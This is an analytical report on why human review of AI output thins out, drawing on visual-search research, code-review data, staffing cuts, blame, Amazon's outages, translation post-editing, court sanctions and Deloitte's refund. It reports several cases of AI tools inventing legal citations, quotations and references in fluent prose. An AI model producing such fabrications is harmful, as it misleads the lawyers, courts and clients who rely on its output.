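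These systems estimated a candidate's ability rather than generating work. For generated work, the closest evidence comes from records of code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research by Yu and colleagues that followed the same reviewers over time as they reviewed pull requests from AI agents. They came to approve more and comment less, as one would expect if they were learning that the work was usually fine. The paper contrasts this with its own finding that more agents' requests now get a human review, but both can be true, because more requests can be reviewed even as each review becomes less thorough.

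### Rare faults

When a system improves, its faults become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things even when they are trying. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The two right-hand columns below apply these results to 10,000 pictures.

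| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Tools in 10,000 pictures | Tools missed in 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5,000 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 1,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The searchers missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare. But when the number of tools fell tenfold, from 1,000 to 100, the number missed fell only about fivefold. If the searchers had kept missing just 7%, they would have missed seven tools instead of 30.

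If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a better system makes review less worthwhile both because there are fewer faults to find and because reviewers find a smaller share of them. If they find only 70% of the faults, the 2% threshold in the earlier example rises to about 2.9%.

The effect occurs in trained professionals as well as untrained volunteers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners. They describe several possible mechanisms. People may give up the search sooner or demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less to things that resemble one.

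The effect also persisted when researchers showed searchers which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at yet, split the picture into two halves, or made people wait before they could answer. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another. Mixing in extra pictures with known targets does help, apparently because targets then seem more common. The equivalent for reviewers would be planting errors in the work they check.

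The enforced wait didn't help, which suggests that haste was not the only reason people missed rare targets. This matters to anyone who wants to set a minimum reviewing time. Some misses do seem to come from haste, though. Searchers in a similar task could catch their own mistakes when they had the chance to correct their last response, which suggests that they had got used to answering "nothing there" and did so too quickly.

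Reviewers may be worst at catching rare kinds of fault, even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees an AI system call an outdated function every day will become good at noticing that, but could still easily miss the one change in 20,000 that exposes customers' private data.

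Looking for a shape in a picture is simpler than deciding whether a paragraph is true, so the exact percentages won't carry over to reviewing documents or code. A person reading her two-hundredth accurate summary of the week probably does stop looking for errors sooner, but how much she misses as a result would need to be measured.

### Speed

Reviewers can also check less by reading everything faster. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied how reading speed affects the share of faults found. Their two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, came from a training method in which programmers review their own work and log the time and the faults. Review speed made a significant difference even after accounting for the programmers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the faults in their code.

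Even slow, deliberate review therefore missed many faults. The recommended rate of 200 lines an hour is also hard to keep up. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by 50 developers at Cisco. The average review covered 1,280 lines, which would take more than six hours at that rate. A few very large changes may account for much of that average, but organisations that consistently hold reviews don't necessarily keep to the recommended speed.

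AI makes this harder because it produces longer changes and more of them. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 18 minutes instead of about ten to read the median pull request at the firm that set out to double its output, and each reviewer had twice as many to read.

Speed is partly a result of the other causes, since a reviewer reads faster when she expects no faults or gains nothing from finding them. Kemerer and Paulk's data are observational, so some slow reviews may have found more faults because the programmer already suspected something. Their programmers also knew the code because they had just written it. Someone reviewing an AI system's code for the first time has to work out what it is meant to do before she can see what is wrong with it, so her safe speed may be lower than 200 lines an hour.

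### Polish

Reviewers often decide how closely to read a document by how it looks, and this works less well for AI output. A human author who misspells names and forgets page numbers has probably been careless with the figures too, but an AI system can write an invented figure in the same confident, tidy prose as a correct one.

Suppose half of a firm's human-written reports look careless and half look neat. In every 100 reports, ten careless-looking ones and two neat ones contain a serious fault. A reviewer who closely reads only the careless-looking half finds ten of the 12 faults. Then an AI system takes over the writing. Twelve reports in 100 still contain a serious fault, but all 100 look neat. If the reviewer keeps the same rule, she reads none of them closely and finds none of the faults, even though her standards haven't changed.

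The maze experiments support part of this account. People followed the AI's route when they had to search for the mistake themselves, but never when a change of colour drew attention to it. Polish similarly removes cues that would have shown a reader where to look, which would also explain why about half of the developers in the survey on AI agents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

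The consulting experiment, since published as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' (2026) *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, is harder to interpret. Fluent writing may have led the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 to check less carefully, but they may also have been saving effort or had good reason to expect the system to be right. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to give reviewers the same faulty content in a fluent version and a clumsy one, and see whether they find fewer faults in the fluent one.

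### A reasonable saving or a misjudgement?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can look the same to an observer as a sensible decision not to search.

Suppose four colleagues at the online shop each approve an AI-written change without comment. Anna read all of hers and found nothing wrong. Ben skipped his because only one in a thousand changes of that kind is faulty. Carla skipped hers because she believes the same about her kind of change, but one in 20 of those is faulty. Dev noticed that the refund on the test order was larger than the price and assumed that the AI system had a reason for it. The shop records all four approvals in the same way, with a name and a time.

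If a check takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes five hours, checking is worthwhile when the fault rate is above 3.3%. Ben was therefore right to skip the check and Carla was wrong to, although they reasoned in the same way. Dev already had the evidence in front of him but gave the AI system's judgement more weight than his own, so his mistake had nothing to do with saving effort.

An investigator could distinguish Ben from Carla by asking each of them beforehand how often such changes are faulty, then comparing their answers with a careful audit. To identify people like Dev, she could put a contradiction where nobody has to search for it, such as a total that obviously disagrees with the two numbers above it. A reviewer who is only saving effort will use evidence that takes no effort to find. Someone who sees the contradiction and still approves the change is showing automation bias.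 The investigator would have to ask those who approved it to describe what they saw, because a reviewer who never looked at the total would also have approved.

Raising the stakes to see whether people check more is a less informative test. Someone who ignores the stakes isn't weighing the pros and cons of checking, but Carla would respond to them and still start from the wrong fault rate.

By these standards, the participants in the maze experiments were mostly saving effort. They checked more when checking was easier or paid better, and they didn't accept mistakes they could plainly see. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable flaw in human thinking. But their design favoured that conclusion, because the training rounds let participants learn how often the AI was wrong. Reviewers at work seldom get such training, so more of them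 are likely to be in Carla's position.

The recruiters, by contrast, trusted their systems too little, even though they knew how accurate the systems were. Those with the practically perfect system rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly every rejection was a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A person can show it towards one system and automation bias towards another.

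The rarity effect seems to come only partly from a choice about where to spend effort. If choice were the only cause, a large enough reward for finding rare targets should cancel the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people did find rare targets more quickly and accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had more influence. A reviewer may therefore decide to look out for a rare, serious fault and still miss it more often than she expects.

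### When reviewers check AI work harder

People don't always check AI work less than human work. Recruiters with the 75% system spent 50% longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Those who had prior experience with AI advice in recruiting slowed down most, by about 16 seconds, compared with 7 for the others, though they were a small group. Since clicks didn't clearly rise, the recruiters probably spent the extra time weighing the system's advice, which was often wrong, against their own impression.

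Some code reviewers behave similarly, such as those who commented slightly more on AI-labelled requests at the firm with the output target, and the surveyed developers who made running code a higher priority if an AI system had written it. They knew or suspected that AI had written the code, and many had presumably seen such code fail.

What the evidence from open-source projects shows depends on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions* found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human requests was 21.5%. Agents' requests therefore receive more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because she didn't write the code and can look at it afresh, but she also chose the task and wants the result.

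Greater suspicion doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate the machine make better decisions, but only because the model assumes that anyone who makes an effort gets the right answer. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. Collins points out that recruiters using the system that was 85% accurate would have been right about 11 percentage points more often if they had accepted all its recommendations.

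The averages in the experiment imply that roughly two thirds of the recommendations those recruiters rejected were correct. With the 75% system, their rejections did about as much good as harm. Overruling yes-or-no recommendations improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled ones are wrong. A lawyer who looks up a cited case and finds that it doesn't exist easily meets that standard, but the recruiters mostly didn't meet it when guessing a stranger's mathematical ability from a short CV.

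## How do targets, staffing and blame decide how much is checked?

An organisation can start checking less without anyone deciding to. Managers set budgets, deadlines and targets, reviewers fit their work into the hours left, and reviews become less thorough because nobody measures thoroughness. When a reviewer weighs ten minutes of checking against an awkward conversation later, her employer largely controls both, often without meaning to.

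### Drift towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen (1997) described this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload staff won't accept, and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency toFkeep away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to keep away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and safety campaigns push back only while someone sustains them.

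People would presumably stop if they could see the boundary, but they often can't, because a well-designed system has several defences and breaching one has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts other people are taking.

Suppose the online shop makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 50 are faulty, and the programmer, the reviewer and the automated checks each catch half of the faults that reach them. About six faults a year get past all three. If the programmer stops reading her code because a reviewer will read it, the number rises to 12 or 13. Nobody is likely to notice one more fault every two months. If the reviewer then stops too, the number rises to 25. His shortcut lets through twice as many extra faults as hers only because she had already stopped checking, which he may not know.

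Rasmussen found the same pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The people responsible for passenger numbers, lorry loads, timetables and docking each tried to keep costs down in their own area, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined to make the ship unstable. He argued that if one mistake had not triggered such an accident, another probably would have later.

He did not think all movement towards the boundary was bad. Commercial success requires working near the edge of accepted practice, and working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a wide margin that erodes under pressure. A firm that inspects every item of a nearly faultless supply has room to move closer. His evidence is weaker on how often the drift ends badly, because he drew on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out firms that drifted and stopped in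 time.

### How a forecast becomes a workload

With AI, the drift can begin when a manager budgets for a forecast time saving. Suppose ten analysts each work 36 hours a week and the team produces 80 reports a week, which is 4.5 hours per report including review. Their manager reads that AI halves the time such work takes and budgets for five analysts, which leaves 2.25 hours per report. In the earlier example, an AI-drafted report took 3.9 hours with a full review and 1.3 hours with a skim, so the five analysts can produce 80 reports only by skimming most of them.

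| Analysts | Hours available per report | Reports with full review | Reports skimmed | Escaped errors per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without AI | 4.5 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, with AI | 4.05 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, with AI | 3.15 | 57 | 23 | about 5 |
| 5, with AI | 2.25 | 29 | 51 | about 10 |

By cutting five posts, the manager has in effect decided that analysts will skim nearly two thirds of the reports, although the budget doesn't mention review. With full review, AI would have justified cutting only one post. If each missed error takes more than about 18 hours to fix, the corrections take more time than the five posts provided.

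There is fairly good evidence that firms set staffing by forecasts. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed executives for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* and concluded that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. Their later report, described in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, advises against this because it "creates risk, not efficiency". HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports an Orgvue survey in which 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in expectation of AI savings later had to rehire. Orgvue sells workforce planning software, so it benefits when careless cuts look expensive.

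The best-known cases are less clear, because executives usually say that AI has already produced the savings. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and attributed the cuts to productivity gains from AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did forecast savings, telling staff in June 2025 that AI would let the company manage with fewer people. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October and 16,000 more the following January, but Jassy later attributed the October cuts to "culture" and to over-hiring during the pandemic.

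Some companies may also be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, cited a weak crypto market as well as AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called this kind of excuse "AI washing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*). A Gartner survey of 350 executives at large companies found that 80% had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns on investment (Angelo, 2026).

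Coinbase's reorganisation shows how a staffing plan can limit review. Managers there now have 15 or more direct reports and are also expected to do hands-on work. If a manager spends half of a 40-hour week on that work, she has at most 80 minutes a week for each person. Coinbase also plans teams that may consist of one person directing AI agents to do the work of engineers, designers and product managers. Unless someone outside such a team reviews its output, only the person who requested the work checks it.

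The remaining staff may also have less time to read carefully. Roytburg cites an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers, whose focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after they adopted AI, while their time on email and messaging more than doubled. However, none of these reports measures review depth before and after job cuts, so the link between fewer staff and less checking is inferred from arithmetic like that in the table.

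### Mandates that count use

Some companies require staff to use AI before anyone knows how much time it saves. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping platform Shopify, told teams in a memo to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people (Fortune, 2025). He also added questions about AI use to performance reviews.

Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* objects that nobody can prove a negative. This is especially hard for a team that wants another reviewer, because an AI system can always produce something that looks like a review. The team has to show that the AI misses faults a person would find, and few teams have counted those faults. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for more thoroughness, although a team could meet it by planting known faults in its work and comparing what the AI and a person find.

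*Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Coinbase's CEO, Armstrong, gave every engineer until the end of the week to start on the company's AI coding tools. He then held a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't, and fired some who had no good reason for not starting. Engineers only had to set the tools up, and didn't need to use them daily until they had received training. But Armstrong also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of the quarter, up from about a third.

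A line of code counts towards that target whether or not anyone has read it, and so did a merged pull request at the firm that set out to double its output. An engineer who spends the afternoon on a careful review adds nothing to the count, and one who rejects a bad AI-written change may lower it. This doesn't prove that the mandates reduced review at either company, and they could even improve review if engineers used the tools to write better tests. The effect depends on what else managers measure, and LeadDev's survey found that more firms tracked AI use than tracked defects after release.

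### Savings now, errors later

A team immediately sees the time it saves on review, but the errors it misses often become another team's work. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a New Relic survey of American technology companies. Leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's code when it arrived for review, and most teams often released it without reading every line. A large majority of the organisations had at least one failure linked to AI-written code within six months. The engineers who keep the software running reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and rewriting such code.

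Suppose AI saves 30 programmers four hours each in a 40-hour week, or 120 hours in total, but ten operations engineers each lose a third of their week, or about 133 hours in total. The firm loses about 13 hours a week overall, but the programmers' manager can truthfully report that the team saved 10% of its time.

New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits if people believe that review misses faults only monitoring can find. Its survey also reports nearly twice as many critical problems in AI-written code as in human code that had passed peer review. Since teams often skipped close reading of the AI-written code, the comparison can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of less review. The records studied by He and colleagues and by Chen and Stratton are better evidence than executives' estimates, and they showed no clear rise in faults. There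 is therefore good evidence that the consequences of a saving are delayed, but not of how large they are.

The delay can also make a reduction in review look successful. Suppose faults take about four months to come to light, and a manager halves review time in January. When she evaluates the change at the end of March, every fault reported by then comes from work reviewed before the change. She is comparing the new policy's savings with the old policy's errors, so even an honest evaluation will favour the new policy. If she then bases next year's budget on the shorter review time, the next forecast saving will come from review time that has already been halved.

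This last step, in which managers take a period without incidents as proof that less review is enough, rests mainly on argument. Hollnagel's saw operator and Rasmussen's accidents show people and organisations learning the wrong lesson from a lack of accidents, but neither example concerns a manager setting a review policy for AI output. Firms' written justifications for reducing review would be better evidence, if they recorded how long the firms had waited before deciding and which faults they had counted.

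### The ETTO fallacy

When an error comes to light, the organisation may blame the reviewer for working at the speed it asked for. Hollnagel calls this the ETTO fallacy, which is demanding that people be efficient and thorough at the same time, then judging afterwards that they should have been thorough wherever efficiency turned out badly. In the overview that Vinson quotes, Hollnagel says that if anything is unreasonable, it is this double requirement.

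Hollnagel's 2023 slides give an example from SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic control. Its goals were to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer, halve costs and reduce environmental impact by 10%. Hollnagel asks whether all four are possible at once. They might be, since new technology can improve several things together. But it is unreasonable for managers to raise the targets and leave staff with the same tools and hours.

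Suppose a reviewer has five hours for 30 pull requests, and the firm's policy calls for a careful half-hour review of each. She can review ten carefully and leave 20 in the queue, or spend ten minutes on each. She spends ten minutes on each, and one of the changes later charges customers twice. An investigator asks why she spent only ten minutes on such an important change. She could have spent half an hour on that change but not on all 30, and she didn't know then, as the investigator does now, which ones mattered.

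Rasmussen explained why such an investigation nearly always finds someone to blame. Rules and instructions can't anticipate every local circumstance, so people never follow them to the letter. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone normally did. Hollnagel told AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, that even when something went wrong, people were trying to do what seemed right given their information, time and resources.

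That is a reason to ask what the reviewer knew at the time, but it doesn't excuse every mistake. If the request clearly said that it changed how the shop charged customers, but she spent her time on the colour of a button, she divided her five hours badly and the criticism is fair. It is unfair if nothing distinguished the faulty change from the other 29.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Automation also exposes the reviewer to blame because she is the last person to have touched the work. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility when a complex system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological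 system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to the summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

Airline pilots, for example, can be blamed when something goes wrong with a system they only partly control. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for it throughout, and courts have upheld this, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

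A reviewer of AI output can always refuse to approve an item, but she has much less control over how many items arrive, how long she has for each or which AI system produced them. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, quotes the software engineer Jez Humble's sarcastic suggestion that the industry should keep pretending people review all the code agents write. A firm that does so still records who approved each change, which gives it someone to blame when a fault escapes, even though approval no longer means that anyone read the change.

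Elish's account rests on a few prominent accidents, so it can't show how often organisations treat people this way. It also doesn't imply that naming a responsible person is useless. The FAA presumably holds pilots responsible partly to make them pay attention, and a firm could justify putting a reviewer's name on every approval in the same way.

### Does a named reviewer take more care?

By Deming's logic, she should check more if a missed fault causes her more trouble. When a missed fault leads to an awkward half-hour conversation, a ten-minute check is worthwhile for her only if the fault rate is above 33%. That threshold falls to about 3% if a missed fault causes her the equivalent of five hours of trouble. Naming one person also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else will check.

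The maze experiments offer some support, because higher bonuses reduced overreliance, but they tested rewards, not accountability. Participants knew that every maze counted towards their bonus, whereas reviewers are blamed months later, and only if someone discovers a fault and traces it back to them. A reviewer who misses one fault a year and has a one-in-ten chance of hearing about it may reasonably give little thought to being blamed.

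The three physicians who saved no significant time with AI-drafted reports were in a situation closer to ordinary work. The study had no comparison group of physicians who weren't responsible for the reports, but their responsibility may well have kept their review thorough. If so, it also removed the time saving that a manager would have budgeted for.

Making a named reviewer responsible doesn't give her more time, either. If she has ten minutes per request and becomes more afraid of mistakes, she can let the queue grow, refuse more changes or move effort from one request to another. If her manager allows none of these, naming a reviewer affects only who gets the blame. Fear may even make the organisation less safe if she hides errors she discovers later or writes needless comments to prove that she read the change. People still disagree about how strong these effects are in the review of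 AI output. The case for naming a reviewer is strongest where she can also delay a release and has enough time to use that power.

### Amazon's extra approvals

Organisations sometimes go back to checking more thoroughly after a failure. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, including one that prevented customers from checking out for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which republished a Financial Times report, quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the problem. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which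 had seen both versions of the note.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that Amazon's remedy was to require a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level colleague. But Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers need no such approval. In a statement, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

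NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to document the change and get two people to review it. One of the outages, which lost 6.3 million orders, followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon's denial concerns new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a rule covering every change to a critical system, but the two accounts of the senior sign-off can't both be right.

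The outages also aren't proof that job cuts weakened review. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, reportedly traced the trend to the third quarter of 2025, before the October layoffs. The layoffs could have made it worse, but they can't have started it.

Amazon's explanation only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The company blamed a "user error" by an engineering team and said the cause was unrelated to AI, although the error began with an AI tool's advice. It had similarly blamed an earlier disruption at its cloud business on a user's mistake in setting access controls, according to GeekWire. But it also said that its systems had let the engineers' error spread further than it should have and that it had updated its guidance, which places some of the responsibility on the system.

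As reported, the reset is close to what Hollnagel calls TETO, because it requires thoroughness only when a change reaches a critical system. However, a second reviewer may add less than managers expect. If two reviewers each independently find 70% of the faults, together they miss 9%. If each checks less carefully because the other is also reading, and finds only 45%, together they miss about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer.

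Requiring a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change would have been harder to sustain. Suppose she has four junior colleagues who each submit ten of these changes a week, and a proper review takes half an hour. She spends 20 hours a week on review, and if AI doubles their output, she spends 40. She would then have to approve some changes without reading them, even though her name would be on all of them. If only one change in ten affects a critical system and she reviews only those, the same doubling raises her review time from two hours a week to four.

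## Does the same thing happen in translation, law, consulting and medicine?

People in some other professions also check AI output too little, though for different reasons. Translation buyers pay less for correcting machine output than for translating, which limits how long a translator can spend on it. Lawyers have filed invented citations that they could have caught in minutes, and a consulting firm sold a government an assurance report with references that didn't exist. In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, researchers deliberately reduced human reading of mammograms and counted the cancers that readers then missed.

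### Translation: the price sets the depth

Translators were correcting machine output long before programmers reviewed AI-written code. This work, called post-editing, combines review and rework because the translator compares the machine's version with the original and corrects it as she goes.

Translation agencies sell two levels of post-editing. In light post-editing, as the content agency greatcontent describes it, the translator changes only what she must to make the text understandable. This suits urgent texts and texts for internal use only. In full post-editing, she revises the text until it is about as good as a human translation, so the client can publish it. The international standard *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output — Requirements* (2017) sets requirements for full post-editing and for post-editors' skills, though ISO has marked it for revision.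 Agencies still define the two levels differently, so a buyer and a translator have to agree on what the text is for, how long it will stay in use and which errors matter.

In translation, a client and a translator can write "light post-editing", a shallow check of machine output, into a contract. A manager who orders it for a supplier's email knows how thorough the check will be. Code review mostly has no equivalent term, so a manager looking at an approved pull request can't tell how thoroughly the code was checked.

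Agencies usually pay for post-editing in one of three ways: a reduced rate per word, an hourly rate, or a rate that depends on how much the translator changed. Reduced rates per word put the most direct pressure on translators to check less. For example, a translator who charges €0.10 a word and translates 400 words an hour earns €200 for a 2,000-word text, or €40 an hour. If an agency orders full post-editing of a text that long at half her rate, she gets €100 and has to finish in two and a half hours to keep earning €40 an hour. If full post-editing takes three and a half hours, she can do it properly for under €29 an hour, or check less and keep her €40.

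Translators who are paid by the amount they change earn little for a sentence they compare with the original and leave alone, although checking it may take as long as correcting it. Under this scheme, the physicians who checked AI-drafted reports and had little to correct would have earned almost nothing for most of their work. Paying this way also gives translators a reason to make changes that the text doesn't need.

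Researchers distinguish the time that post-editing takes from the number of edits and the mental effort, since a text can need few edits but a lot of thought. Studies have generally found that full post-editing is faster than translating from scratch, but how much faster varies widely with the text, the languages and the translator. They have often found no more errors in the result, though its wording tends to stay closer to the machine's. However, translators in an experiment know that someone will assess their work, and they may lose nothing by taking longer, so these results are weak evidence about translators who have to double their speed to keep their income.

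Many clients buy translations because they can't read one of the two languages, so they see the lower price immediately but may never learn that a sentence is missing a "not".

### Law: cheap checks that nobody makes

A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by looking it up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a New York lawyer filed two briefs that cited invented cases. She told the court that her usual process includes checking every citation by hand against legal databases. The judge fined her $2,500 and concluded that she can't have followed that process here, because a manual check would have exposed each fake instantly.

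Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is an online database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

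Some faults are harder to find than an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. About 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up the name of each case would catch only about half of these. To catch the rest, somebody has to open the decision and search it for the quotation, or read enough to know what the court held.

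Lawyers still need to check the output of software made for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. The products have presumably improved since. But at a rate of 17%, a lawyer who relies on ten answers has an 84% chance that at least one contains a hallucination, if the errors are independent. At that rate, no plausible saving of time or money would justify skipping the checks.

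#### From draft to filing

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to keep certain evidence out of the trial. A law clerk checked the first draft and found fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. He also granted part of the motion.

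The clerk's review caught faults and gave the lawyer strong evidence that the brief had a high fault rate. The rework failed because the lawyer gave it to the same system that had invented the quotations, and nobody checked the result. He told the court he had believed the output was accurate. This is closer to automation bias than to a sensible saving of effort, since he already knew the first draft was wrong.

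A filing can also pass through several people who each follow Hollnagel's rule "It has been checked earlier by someone else". In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in one case cited nonexistent decisions, and barred two of them from her district for two years. She warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel", that is, when signing a brief that colleagues elsewhere have written.

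Judges are usually the last people who could catch an invented case, but some have issued orders that cite one. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to people who didn't exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court acknowledged that the draft should never have gone onto the record. In October 2026 an appeal court removed the judge from the case.

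#### Have sanctions slowed the flow?

Sanctions have not visibly reduced the number of cases, although growth has probably slowed since 2025. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. Vaquill counts 14 entries involving American lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026.

Most of that rise seems to have come before 2026. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day by December, when his list stood at 712. The list reached 1,455 on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October, growing by about five cases a day in both periods. The rate could have levelled off partly because of sanctions, and partly because Charlotin maintains the list himself and can add only so many cases a day.

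Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the share of them that contain fabrications is unknown. If AI use in legal work doubled while the number of fabrication cases stayed level, that share fell by half. Courts also decide these cases weeks or months after the filing, so a change in lawyers' habits over the summer might not appear in the figures yet.

The usual penalty is a weak reason to check. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers include a dollar amount, and the median is $3,000. If checking a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300, a fine of that size justifies the check only if skipping it brings at least a one-in-ten chance of being fined. The other consequences can be much worse. In June 2026 an appeal court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and The Straits Times quotes Charlotin as saying a lawyer's credibility ends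 up "in tatters". Those losses should persuade anyone who considers them beforehand to check, but a lawyer who trusts the output has no reason to consider them.

Courts also often base the penalty on what the lawyer did after someone found the fakes. In several of the orders that Vaquill quotes, judges wrote that a prompt and honest admission would probably have led to a lighter sanction. This encourages lawyers to correct the record, which limits the damage. It also means that a lawyer who is ready to apologise can expect a lighter penalty for not checking.

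The missed check also burdens other people. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, wrote in January that such filings waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. An opponent may spend hours searching for a case before concluding that it doesn't exist, far longer than the author would have needed to look it up.

### Consulting: a client that paid for assurance

A client buys an assurance review so that it can rely on something it can't easily check itself. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to examine the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break the rules of their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

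Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread problems with the system (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). It also contained three academic references that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to Refund Government After Admitting AI Errors in $440K Report*).

An outside academic, Christopher Rudge, found the errors and identified them as AI hallucinations, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Emails released by DEWR show that the department heard of an academic's concerns through a journalist's enquiry and demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day. On 27 August it passed on a second query, about the report's citations of court cases.

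The department published a corrected version on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI, refunded a little over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract, and apologised in writing to the head of the department. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again to make further corrections, but did not describe them on its page.

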